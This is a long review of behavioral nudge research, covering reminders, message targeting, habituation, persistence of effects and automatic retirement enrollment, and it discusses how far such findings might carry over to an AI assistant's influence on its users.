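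A better test compares reminders with messages that give information. If reminders work on existing intentions, they should help people who had a flu shot last year, while information should help people who didn't. *Targeting Behavioral Interventions Based on Past Behavior* (Brody, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 14,760 patients with upcoming doctor's appointments. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Nudges*, a simple reminder raised vaccination by 3.8 points among patients who had had a shot the year before and had no effect on the others. Among patients who hadn't had a shot the year before and who watched a video, a video correcting misconceptions about the vaccine raised uptake by 3.8 points. However, the difference between the video's effects on the two groups could be due to chance.

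Brody and colleagues repeated the test with nearly 3 million customers of a pharmacy chain. The reminder again worked better for people who had had a shot the year before, though the gain was only about 1 point. The information had no effect on either group. The pharmacy had insisted on a short text instead of a video, so the trial doesn't show whether a fuller explanation would have worked. The replicated finding about reminders is the best support for the idea that they act on intentions people already have.

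### Unwanted choices and changes of supplier

Saccardo and colleagues conclude that nudges mostly help people do what they already intend, and suggest that this should ease worries that nudges push people into choices they don't want. That is reasonable for reminders, since people can ignore them.

The conclusion doesn't extend to defaults, which the 123 trials didn't include. A default can influence people who have no intention to act, and it can keep people on an option they don't want, as with the participants who preferred Google but never switched back from Bing.

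People who get a reminder may already intend to act but not have decided where or when. Many of the patients who responded to UCLA's text would have got the vaccine anyway, but not necessarily at UCLA. The text raised the number of patients UCLA vaccinated within four weeks by 26%, but raised the number vaccinated anywhere in California by only 3%. Most of UCLA's increase came from other clinics, so the 26% would matter to a clinic competing for patients, while a health department trying to protect more people would care about the 3%.

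An assistant that preselects a supplier of printer paper may not change how much paper its user buys overall, since the user needs paper either way, but it may have a large effect on which supplier the user buys from. Whether this counts as influence again depends on the outcome being measured. Purchases that switch from another supplier count toward the effect on the preselected supplier's sales, but they have to be subtracted when measuring the effect on the total amount of paper bought.

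The same applies to timing. Saccardo and colleagues point out that earlier vaccinations are valuable during an epidemic, even if the total number stays the same. A user who buys a coat this week instead of waiting for next month's sale still buys one coat, but the seller gets a higher price.

### The best message for each person

When people respond differently, choosing a message for each of them can achieve more than sending everyone the same one. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, measure the benefit against the best single message:

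gain from targeting = average result when each person gets their best message − average result of the best single message.

Suppose half of an assistant's users are early risers and half are night owls, and 20% of each group would exercise on a given day without any message. A well-timed message raises this to 30%, but a badly timed one annoys people and lowers it to 10%.

| | Early risers | Night owls | Average |
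|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Morning message to everyone | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Evening message to everyone | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Best message for each group | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A trial of either message would find an average effect of zero. But an assistant that has data on how each user responds can choose messages that raise the share of users who exercise that day by 10 percentage points, or 10,000 more people out of 100,000.

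Targeting helps only if the best message differs from person to person. It isn't enough for a message to work better for some people than for others. If the morning message raised exercise to 30% among early risers and 24% among night owls, while the evening message raised it to 22% in both groups, everyone should get the morning message.

For two messages, Shchetkina and Berman derive a formula for the gain, assuming that people's results under each message follow a bell curve. Let Δ be the difference between the two messages' averages, σ the standard deviation of people's results under the same message, and ρ the correlation between a person's results under one message and under the other. Then

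gain = θ × φ(Δ/θ) − Δ × [1 − Φ(Δ/θ)], where θ = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)).

Here θ measures how much the difference between the two messages varies from person to person, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

Suppose people's chances of acting under each message have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5, so θ is 2. If the messages do equally well on average, targeting gains 0.8 points. If one message is 2 points better on average, the gain falls to 0.17 points, because few people do better with the other. If the averages are equal but the correlation is 0.9, the gain is 0.36 points.

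People's responses to different messages are likely to be highly correlated when the messages are similar, since those who respond to one flu-shot reminder will mostly respond to another. In the two sets of flu-shot trials that Shchetkina and Berman studied, lowering this correlation would have increased the gain from targeting more than an equal percentage change in any other factor. Targeting may therefore help an assistant with two very different messages more than one with twenty similar ones. Adding a message can even reduce the gain if it suits nearly everyone.

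### Targeting in field trials

The formula assumes that the best message for each person is known, but researchers have to estimate it from the responses of similar people. Shchetkina and Berman applied five common methods to two megastudies that sent patients text messages about flu shots. With 22 texts from Walmart, targeting improved on the best single text by 4%. With 19 texts from two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, it improved on the best single text by 18%. Much of the difference is because the health systems had more useful information about each patient, including past flu shots.

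If a program picks the message with the highest estimated effect for each person, it will often pick one whose trial estimate was high by chance, and the actual gain will be smaller than estimated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that accounts for this uncertainty. On the Walmart data, the method found a personalized policy that raised the vaccination rate by 4%, while the usual approach found no significant improvement.

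When there is only one kind of message, targeting means deciding who gets it. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied texts and emails that reminded community college students in New York to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The messages also included planning prompts and warnings about losing money. They raised the share of students who filed by June 30 by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 (from 37% to 43%) and by 12.1 points in 2018 (from 38% to 50%). Students could still file after that date, so some of the gain may have come from students who would have filed later anyway.

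Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data, which covered 25,167 students, to estimate how much of the gain would have remained if only half of them had received the reminders. Choosing that half at random would have kept half of the gain. Choosing the students least likely to file on their own, who might seem to need help most, would have kept less than a third. The best method would have kept about 75%, with an interval from 67% to 84%.

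That method assumed that the reminders multiplied every student's odds of filing by the same amount, so it predicted the largest percentage-point gains for students with a middling chance of filing. It did better than a more flexible method, which tried to learn each student's response directly and kept 68%. Individual responses are hard to estimate even with thousands of students, but a simple rule based on how likely people are to act without a reminder can capture much of the useful variation.

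Athey and colleagues found no evidence that the reminders put any students off, so sending them to everyone would have produced the most applications. The benefit of targeting was sending fewer messages. For an assistant, keeping three-quarters of the gain with half the interruptions could be a good trade, since people easily tire of notifications.

Newer trials use AI to choose or write the messages, but many can't isolate the gain from personalization. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a Singaporean health app that sent one algorithmically chosen nudge a day for 12 weeks. The comparison group received no nudges, so the trial can't separate the effect of choosing nudges well from the effect of sending them at all. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), 54 people rated messages personalized by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, at about 3.8 out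 of 5 and the other messages at about 2.7. These ratings reflect how much people liked the messages, which is weak evidence that they would act on them.

In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured electricity and hot water use in a trial with 233 students in Beijing dormitories. Every week for five weeks, one group received an image of their usage. Another group received the same image along with advice from a language model, based on each student's profile, recent usage and earlier replies. Students who received the advice cut their electricity use by 32% from its starting level, compared with 16% for those who received only the image. For hot water, the reductions were 14% and 12%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

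The electricity result is large, but only 169 students provided enough usable readings. The dormitory meters also couldn't detect electricity used elsewhere, so a student who charged a laptop in the library would have appeared to save electricity. Estimates of individual responses suggest that the advice had the largest effect on students who already cared more about the environment, which resembles the pattern with vaccination reminders.

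The trial also compared personalized advice with no advice, so some of the extra saving may have come from tips that would have worked just as well if every student had received the same ones. To measure the gain from personalization, the researchers would have needed another group that received the best general advice.

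## How long the effects last

The students in Beijing got advice for five weeks, but people may use an assistant for years. Whether its influence lasts depends on three things that studies of "long-term effects" often treat as one. The first is habituation, which happens when a user who gets a reminder to exercise every evening gradually stops responding to it. The second is persistence, the share of the effect that remains after the reminders stop. The third is whether a message leads the user to do something once that has a lasting effect. For example, a user may set up an automatic transfer to savings, which then goes through every month even if the user never thinks about saving again.

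### While the prompts continue

HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity, provides some of the most detailed evidence on habituation. In its first trial, 44 adults used the app for six weeks. Five times a day, at times each participant had chosen, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion, so the researchers could compare steps over the next half hour with and without one. Without a suggestion, participants averaged 253 steps in that half hour.

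| Suggestion | Extra steps at the start | Average over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 167 (66%) | 35 (14%, could be chance) |
| To take a walk | 271 (107%) | 59 (24%) |
| To interrupt sitting | – | No detectable effect |

The six-week average for walking suggestions combines a large early effect with a much smaller later one. If the effect had fallen in a straight line from 271 steps at the start to 59 at the midpoint, it would have reached zero around day 27. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the effect was no longer detectable by day 29, which roughly matches this estimate. The trial was small enough to miss a modest effect, so some response may have remained, but a longer trial would probably have found a lower average.

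The average can also hide an effect that fades quickly. Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, reanalyzed the step counts of 37 participants minute by minute. People typically began to respond about 10 minutes after a suggestion, and the response tapered off after about 40 minutes. Suggestions to interrupt sitting had a larger effect than walking suggestions at first but faded much faster, which may be why the original analysis found no average effect for the sitting suggestions. Yu and Qian suggest that more varied messages might slow the decline.

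A later trial sent more varied messages, less often. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied 108 heart patients in rehabilitation programs, who received about one text a day for six months from a pool of 284. During the first 30 days, a text raised the number of steps patients took in the next hour by 17% among those with a Fitbit watch. The increase was 10% among those with an Apple Watch, which could be due to chance. After that, the results differed between the two devices, so the trial doesn't show a consistent effect beyond the first month.

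HeartSteps II, a year-long successor to HeartSteps, covered 79 overweight adults in Southern California (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*). An algorithm learned from their responses when to suggest a walk. The app suggested a break from sitting only when a participant's tracker had counted fewer than 150 steps in 40 minutes (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*).

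De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, analyzed ten of these participants, chosen partly because their data were fairly complete. Each additional message in a day was associated with about 13 to 26 more page views in the app, depending on the person, but with no direct gain in walking. For five of the ten, more page views were associated with more steps. Messages may therefore have helped indirectly by getting people to look at their progress, though people may also open the app more on days when they are already active.

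This analysis can't show whether the response faded over the year, because its model uses a fixed relationship between messages and behavior. The ten participants were also probably more engaged than the rest.

People's attention to messages can fade even when they volunteered to receive them. In an eight-week mental health program described in *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement with Digital Mental Health* (2025), participants replied to text messages on 93% of days in the first week and 47% in the last. They said the messages had become predictable, and one compared replying to "a chore". These figures measure only engagement with the messages, so they don't show whether the program's effect on mental health also declined.

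Personalization by AI might keep messages interesting for longer. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested videos in which AI software put the participant's face on the body of a fitter person doing the same exercise. In a one-week experiment with 28 people, the videos improved performance, while motivational messages in a copy of the participant's voice had no significant effect.

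The researchers then ran a four-week study of 31 people, comparing the videos with a control group. The video group performed better throughout, but its rate of improvement slowed after two weeks. In interviews, participants said they got used to the videos but also adopted the fitter version of themselves as a goal. A lasting difference in performance is therefore compatible with habituation, since people may have gained strength or confidence in the first two weeks and kept it, even if later videos added little. The videos continued to the end, so the study can't show how people would have performed if the videos had stopped.

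### Habituation or a new habit?

A shrinking response to prompts can also mean that they worked. Suppose a HeartSteps user initially takes 253 steps in a half hour without a suggestion and 420 with one. Six weeks later, the user has formed a habit of walking and takes 420 steps either way. The measured effect of a suggestion has fallen from 167 steps to zero, although the user now walks more without one. If the user had begun to ignore the app instead, the measured effect would also be zero, but the user would take 253 steps either way.

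To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how much people would have walked if they had never received suggestions. The first HeartSteps trial had no group that received none, so *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) uses the random timing of the suggestions to estimate whether those sent in the first five weeks made people more active in the sixth. The estimated average effect of one suggestion was 69 more steps per day in week six, with an interval from −107 to 245, so the analysis found no clear sign of a lasting change.

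Earlier suggestions seemed to matter more. The first one added an estimated 344 steps a day in week six, but the interval, from −74 to 761, includes zero. A single notification would have added about 2,400 steps over that week, which is hard to believe when it added 167 in the half hour after it arrived. The app also kept sending suggestions in week six, so even a precise estimate wouldn't show what people do once the prompts stop.

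How quickly people habituate to prompts probably depends on how often they receive them. HeartSteps sent two or three suggestions on a typical day, whereas the Ontario tax letters, which kept their effect the second time, came a year apart. Habituation to an assistant's daily reminders is likely to be closer to that seen in HeartSteps.

*Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says the next version of HeartSteps will try to make people feel better about physical activity, instead of maximizing their steps in the next half hour as before. It cites evidence that these feelings are more closely related to whether people stay active than short bouts of activity are.

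### After the prompts stop

A megastudy by Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week gym programs among about 61,000 members of an American fitness chain. During the four weeks, 45% of the programs significantly increased gym visits, by 9% to 27%. Only 8% had a significant effect after they ended.

The number of programs with a significant gain fell from about 24 of the 54 while they ran to about four afterward. If none had a lasting effect, about one would still show a significant gain by luck. But counting significant results exaggerates how much of the effect disappeared. A program that raised visits by 12% while it ran and by 6% afterward would have kept half its effect, yet the 6% gain might be too small to detect. The programs also combined planning and reminders with small payments, so the results don't show how long the effect of a reminder alone would last.

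*A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) found that the effect of notifications about app use disappeared within a week after they stopped. Participants spent an average of 41 hours and 26 minutes on their phones in the week before the notifications, and 38 hours and 57 minutes in the week with them. In the week after, the average was 42 hours and 26 minutes, an hour more than at the start. Because the study compared three successive weeks, other changes in people's routines could have contributed to these differences.

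Some effects outlast the messages. In the trial of monthly medication letters, the gain in adherence was as large in the three months after the letters stopped as it was while they were arriving. The letters may have helped patients establish a routine, or some patients may have made a single change, such as arranging automatic refills. Refill records alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

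Environmental research has more follow-ups, though many are short. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) pooled 83 studies of measures such as energy-saving tips, appeals and nudges. Half of the interventions lasted a week or less. Only 15 studies checked whether changes lasted, and half of their estimates came from follow-ups of 6.5 weeks or less.

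Nisa and colleagues found no evidence that the effects lasted. The average effect in the intended direction was d = 0.093 while the interventions were running and 0.13 after they ended, but the later estimate is much less certain, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42. That range includes both no effect and one several times as large as the original, so the data are too sparse to show whether the changes lasted.

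*How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) pooled 140 effects of environmental nudges from 42 publications, with 613,894 participants. The average effect was d = 0.30, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.41, but this average includes short-term effects, so it isn't the size of the lasting effect. In an analysis of 61 effects over time, the long-term effects were still positive but smaller than the short-term ones.

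The nudges became less effective over time. Their effect remained statistically significant up to 60 days after the intervention, and the results varied more after that. Some nudges may last much longer than 60 days, while others may have faded well before then. Publication bias may also have inflated the 0.30 estimate, since the correction by Hardaker and colleagues reduced the average for a similar set of climate studies from 0.093 to zero.

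Even a reliable measure of how long an effect lasts would not show why it lasted. Meter readings might show that a household uses less electricity two months after a campaign, but not whether this is because its members now turn off the lights or because someone replaced an old refrigerator during the campaign.

### One-time acts that keep working

In *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues separated the effects of habits from those of equipment by studying homes whose residents moved out. They used 38 field experiments with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' and suggest ways to save. When the original residents moved, the reports for that home stopped and the residents took their habits with them, but any insulation or more efficient heating system stayed in the home.

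Suppose homes that received the reports used 20 fewer kilowatt-hours a month than control homes. This saving can be divided into two parts:

saving before the move = saving from the house + saving from the residents.

After the original residents leave, only the part of the energy saving that comes from the house should remain. Suppose the reports originally saved 20 kilowatt-hours per home. If the new residents of those homes use 10 fewer kilowatt-hours than the new residents of control homes, then half of the saving came from the house. Brandon and colleagues found that half of the reduction in energy use stayed with the home, and they conclude that the reports had led people to adopt more efficient technology.

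The comparison with control homes is essential because new residents may use more or less energy than the previous ones for many reasons. The comparison works if the reports didn't affect who moved out or who moved in. For example, if households that had invested in their homes were less likely to move, the homes with new residents would not represent the rest well. Better insulation might also attract buyers who care more about saving energy.

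Even if the comparison is sound, the half that disappeared may not all have been habit. Some may have come from efficient appliances that people took with them, and some from an immediate response to each report, which would have ended when the reports did. Once the original residents left, the house's meter couldn't show whether they kept saving energy elsewhere.

A thermostat schedule is hard to classify as either technology or habit. If a resident programs lower night temperatures after reading a report, that schedule becomes the default for the next resident. If the next resident never changes it, the saving continues even though nobody bought anything.

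Defaults can keep working because people don't have to act again to keep them. An automatic transfer to savings, for example, continues until the user cancels it, runs out of money or closes the account. Defaults don't depend on a repeated response, so habituation isn't the main threat to their effects. Those effects can still fade as people reconsider, as they did over two months among Google users who had switched to Bing.

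Getting a user to set up a recurring action once can achieve more than repeatedly reminding them to do it by hand. Suppose a monthly reminder to save leads 20 of 1,000 users to make an extra transfer in the first month, and that number halves each month afterward. The reminders produce about 40 transfers over a year. If a single message instead leads 10 users to set up a monthly transfer, and 5% of the remaining ones are canceled each month, it produces about 92 transfers over the same period.

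The same is true of choices that benefit a seller. If an assistant gets its user to confirm a repeat order for printer paper, the supplier keeps receiving orders without further prompting. Someone who looked only at the assistant's recent messages would find nothing to explain these purchases.

### What a follow-up can show

To interpret a trial's follow-up, one should ask what was still in place when the researchers measured the outcome.

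| In place at the time of measurement | What the trial can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts and the original people (HeartSteps, AI fitness videos) | Whether the response to the prompts fades | Whether any change would survive without the prompts |
| The original people, but no prompts (gym megastudy, phone notifications) | How much of the effect remains | Whether a habit or a one-time act maintains it |
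| The house, but neither the reports nor the original residents (home energy reports) | How much of the saving comes from changes to the house | Whether the original residents kept their new habits |

Researchers need a randomized comparison at follow-up. People may exercise less in winter whether or not they ever received a prompt, so a decline after the prompts stop doesn't by itself show that the effect has faded.

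The length of a follow-up can also be misleading. A trial that sends prompts for a year and measures behavior throughout can reveal much about habituation, but it can't show whether the effect persists after the prompts stop. A trial with four weeks of prompts followed by four weeks without them can show this, but only for the last four weeks.

For an action that people complete once, such as getting a particular vaccination, the gap between the groups can shrink only if the control group catches up, as it did in the first UCLA trial. People who have been vaccinated stay vaccinated when the reminders stop.

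## When small effects add up and when they cancel

People get a particular vaccination once, but an assistant can remind its user to exercise or save hundreds of times a year. Even if each prompt does little, the total might seem bound to become large. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each prompt changes behavior slightly.
2. Part of each change lasts until the next prompt.
3. The assistant sends many prompts.
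4. Therefore, its total influence becomes large.

Psychologists have used similar reasoning to defend small effects. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call a correlation of 0.05 "very small" for explaining a single event but potentially consequential in the long run. That correlation corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.1, roughly the effect of adding a planning box to the flu-shot letter. The reasoning goes back to a 1985 paper by Robert Abelson about baseball. A batter's skill explains very little of what happens in one turn at bat, but over a season good batters get clearly more hits than poor ones.

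*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) argues that psychological research is unlikely to meet Abelson's assumptions. Small departures from them can greatly change the long-term effect, which can end up smaller than the effect of a single event even without habituation.

Suppose a daily prompt increases a user's activity by the same amount every day, with a Cohen's d of 0.05 for a single day. If each person's activity were unrelated from day to day, then over 100 days the total gain would grow 100 times but the random variation only 10 times, so d would reach 0.5. But active people tend to be active every day. If the correlation between a person's days is 0.25, the differences between people add up almost as fast as the gain, and d reaches only about 0.10. If the prompt works only on the first day, d over the 100 days falls to 0.005 even when the days are unrelated,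 because the other 99 days add variation but no gain.

When the prompt works every day, the user does the same amount of extra activity whether d is 0.5 or 0.10. Extra actions and percentage points therefore measure accumulated influence better than d does.

### A model of repeated prompts

The argument doesn't mention whether the fiftieth prompt works as well as the first. A simple model can include this. Let x(t) be the influence after t prompts, in percentage points, starting from zero. Let b be the effect of the first prompt, r the share of existing influence that people retain from one prompt to the next, and d the share of its strength that a prompt keeps at each repetition (this d has nothing to do with Cohen's). Then

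x(t+1) = r × x(t) + b × d^t.

A low r means poor persistence, and a low d means fast habituation. The table shows the results when the first prompt adds 1 percentage point. The values of r and d are illustrations, not estimates for a real assistant.

| Retained (r) | Strength kept (d) | After 10 prompts | After 20 | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 pp | 2.0 pp | 2.0 pp | 2 pp |
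| 0.9 | 1 | 6.5 pp | 8.8 pp | 9.9 pp | 10 pp |
| 1 | 0.9 | 6.5 pp | 8.8 pp | 9.9 pp | 10 pp |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 pp | 2.7 pp | 0.3 pp | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 pp | 20 pp | 50 pp | Keeps growing |

If prompts never weaken, the total levels off at b ÷ (1 − r). With r = 0.5, for example, a total of 2 points loses 1 point before the next prompt, which adds 1 back. If r and d are both 0.9, the total peaks at about 3.9 points around the tenth prompt. After that, the prompts are too weak to replace what fades, and the total falls toward zero.

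The totals are the same after each prompt whether a tenth of the accumulated influence fades between prompts (r = 0.9) or all of it lasts but each prompt is a tenth weaker than the one before (r = 1). Once the assistant stops prompting, the 10 points start to fade in the first case but remain in the second.

Sending many prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a large total effect. Sending them more often may not help either, because although people have less time to forget between prompts, they probably habituate faster.

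The model also puts no ceiling on the total effect. Once reminders have changed the behavior of everyone who was willing but forgetful (perhaps 1% of the pharmacy's patients), more reminders have no one left to affect. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues list other obstacles to accumulation, such as that people may resist being pushed or may drift back to their usual level. They argue that anyone who expects a small effect to add up should explain why such obstacles won't cancel it.

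### What compounding would add

Effects compound when earlier influence makes later prompts stronger, which it did not do in the cases discussed so far. For example, a user who liked the last supplier an assistant picked may look less closely at the next one. Each time the user responds to a prompt, the assistant also gets data about when they are likely to act.

Suppose each percentage point of existing influence strengthens the next prompt by a proportion c. Without habituation, the model becomes

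x(t+1) = r × x(t) + b × (1 + c × x(t)) = (r + bc) × x(t) + b.

Compounding has the same effect as better retention. Raising c from 0 to 0.05 increases the long-run total from 2 points to 2.2 when r is 0.5, but from 10 to 20 when r is 0.9. If r + bc reaches 1, the total keeps growing until it reaches a ceiling instead of leveling off. Habituation limits this growth. When r and d are both 0.9, the same compounding raises the peak only from 3.9 to 4.4 points, and the total still falls to zero.

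Better data probably can't strengthen prompts indefinitely. Once an assistant sends the best message at the best time, more data helps little, and the gains from targeting in the flu-shot megastudies were modest. A user's trust can also fall. If a bad order leads them to check every later one, c is negative, and at −0.05 the 10-point total shrinks to 6.7.

### Retirement saving as a test

Retirement saving provides a real test of whether small effects add up over several years. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a plan in which employees save part of their pay and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Under automatic enrollment, employees contribute a default share of every paycheck unless they opt out. Contributions continue without further action, so the default's effect should be likely to add up.

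Automatic enrollment in retirement savings plans produced large early gains in participation. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large company that began enrolling new employees automatically. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) report in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* that participation among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company rose from 37% to 86%. At other large employers, the gain was 50 to 67 percentage points after six months and 31 to 34 after three years.

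Participation rates don't measure how much people save, however. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees in Madrian and Shea's study kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments. Some of them might have chosen a higher rate if they had signed up themselves. In 2001, Madrian and Shea warned that automatic enrollment may lower total 401(k) saving after only a few years, compared with plans that require an active decision (quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck*, 2011).

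*Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the early gain lasts at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrollment, automatic increases or both. Automatic increases raise an employee's contribution by 1% of income each year, up to a maximum, unless the employee opts out. The policies applied only to new hires, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after a policy began with 55,937 hired in the year before.

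For each employee, they calculated the constant share of pay that would have produced the same savings by the time the employee left, assuming a return of 5% a year. They then estimated the policies' effect on this rate in several ways. When they simply extrapolated from the first year and assumed that 85% of employees accept automatic increases, the average effect was an increase of 2.6% of income. When they accounted for employees' later behavior, it was 0.6%.

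| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrollment (4 firms) | Automatic increases added to it (2 firms) | Both introduced together (3 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year extrapolated, 85% accept increases | – | 1.82% | 3.50% |
| Actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.20% | 0.82% | 3.12% |
| Five years of contributions | 1.84% | 0.66% | 2.41% |
| Forfeited employer contributions | 1.48% | 0.60% | 1.84% |
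| Withdrawals | 0.62% | 0.23% | 0.81% |

Each row adds one correction to the row above. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the corrections, since employees can't withdraw money they have already forfeited.

### Where the gains went

Part of the gap closed because employees hired before automatic enrollment raised their contributions over time. The automatically enrolled employees kept saving, but the default's influence shrank as the others caught up, which lowers r in the model.

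Employees were also less passive than the early research suggested. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrollment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

Many employees rejected the automatic increases. The 85% acceptance rate came from an earlier study that mostly counted opt-outs from before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues found that, across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. These figures count people already at or above the maximum as not accepting. Among those below it, the rates were 54%, 48% and 39%. Contributions grew at similar rates with and without the policy, so most employees who accepted would probably have saved more anyway.

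Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in a larger group of plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Those rates raise the estimates to 0.87% of income for automatic increases and 1.11% for both policies together, still far below the first-year figures.

Job changes did the most to reduce the savings gains from automatic enrollment. Depending on the firm, 43% to 90% of employees left within five years. Many plans let employees keep the employer's contributions only after several years, so people who left early often forfeited them. Employees also cashed out 42% of their balances when they left. Automatic enrollment had created many small accounts, which were especially likely to be cashed out because employers could pay out balances below $1,000 without asking the employee.

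Someone who changes jobs may also start again at a low default contribution rate. Laibson has suggested a shared database to show new employers what employees contributed before, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. An assistant that stays with its user could provide that information without a database, so its influence might last better through job changes.

Whether withdrawals should count against automatic enrollment depends on the outcome being measured. If the outcome is money saved for retirement, they should count, because a contribution that an employee later withdraws and spends is no longer saved. The retirement researcher David Blanchett told NBC San Diego that withdrawals are a separate policy issue, since people withdraw savings with or without automatic enrollment. That is reasonable if the question is whether the default gets people to contribute. On that measure,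 the effect at the four firms with automatic enrollment alone was 1.48% of income.

Some of the remaining saving may also come from borrowing. Beshears and colleagues describe a British study of small employers that had to introduce automatic enrollment on randomly assigned dates. Each month of enrollment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension contributions and £7 to their unsecured debt, so the added debt offset about a fifth of the new saving.

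Nine firms are a small sample, and the estimates ranged from almost zero to 1.37% of income. The calculation also assumes that people repeat the same behavior in every later job. Still, larger samples show a similar decline. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel, and found that the large gains after 12 months had become modest by 36 months.

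At the firms with automatic enrollment alone, the lasting effect was 0.62% of income. That is much less than the participation figures suggest, but it isn't trivial, since it was about a fifth of what employees hired earlier were saving.

### The next employer

If automatic enrollment taught people to save, its influence could compound, because they would be more willing to join the next plan. An earlier version of the paper, Choukhmane (2019), tested this while Britain was phasing in automatic enrollment, starting with the largest employers. Some workers moved from a firm that already had automatic enrollment to a smaller one where they still had to sign up. Choukhmane compared them with people who joined the same firm in the same year from an employer without it.

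The workers who had been under automatic enrollment were about 12 percentage points less likely to join the new plan, and their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay. The participation estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 1 to 25 points, but it suggests that automatic enrollment did not create a saving habit. These workers may have felt less need to save because they already had more savings, or they may have assumed that the new employer would enroll them too.

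In the savings experiment in Afghanistan, by contrast, employees whom the firm had enrolled by default were more likely to choose to save afterward. They made that choice at the same firm and about a kind of account they had already used, whereas the British workers had to join an unfamiliar plan at a new job. Experience with a default may therefore strengthen later influence in the same setting without carrying over to a new one. An assistant stays in the same setting for longer than an employer does, so the British result is weaker evidence against compounding in an assistant's case.

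### One behavior or many decisions

Retirement saving tests depth, which means pushing one behavior repeatedly. An assistant can also have breadth, by influencing many different decisions once each.

Setting a more demanding default can lead more people to opt out of it. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues found that only 25% of employees were still at that unusually high default a year after being hired, compared with about half in studies of lower defaults. Assuming equal salaries, a quarter of a workforce staying at a 12% default would save 3% of total pay, the same amount as half staying at a 6% default.

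Breadth works differently. If an assistant influences n decisions and changes each with probability b, then

expected number of changed decisions = n × b.

With 300 decisions a year and an effect of 1 percentage point on each, the assistant changes about three decisions per user. Nothing has to last from one decision to the next, so r drops out of the calculation. The objections to accumulation therefore apply differently:

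| Objection | One behavior, pushed repeatedly | Many decisions, pushed once each |
|---|---|---|
| The effect fades between prompts | Applies | Doesn't matter once the user has acted |
| People habituate | Applies to reminders, much less to defaults | Applies if all the reminders arrive as similar notifications |
| Few people are left to move | Applies | Applies to each decision separately, so the total can still grow |
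| Others catch up | Applies | Applies to actions people would take later anyway, but not to which supplier gets an order |
| People compensate elsewhere | Applies, as with saving and debt | Applies when decisions compete for the same time or money |
| Effects point in different directions | Rarely applies | Applies to any total that combines the decisions |

Seemingly separate decisions can affect each other. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which reminders to pay credit card bills increased overdraft fees on checking accounts. An assistant that prompted its user to pay a credit card bill, save more and book a trip could similarly undo some of its own influence. But they also cite a laboratory experiment suggesting that good defaults free people's attention for other tasks, so an assistant that takes over routine choices might help its user with other decisions.

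Whether many small effects cancel also depends on whose total is measured. Suppose a user places 300 orders a year, and the assistant's preselection of a supplier changes the choice in 10% of them, or 30 orders. If the assistant always preselects the same supplier, that supplier gains all 30. If it preselects whichever supplier is cheapest that day, the 30 orders may be spread across so many suppliers that none gains much.

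## Whether trial results carry over to an AI assistant

Most of the trials described so far tested letters, texts, phone calls and forms prepared in advance for thousands of people. Unlike a letter, an AI assistant can wait until the recipient is free, answer a question or place an order, so its influence may differ from what those trials found.

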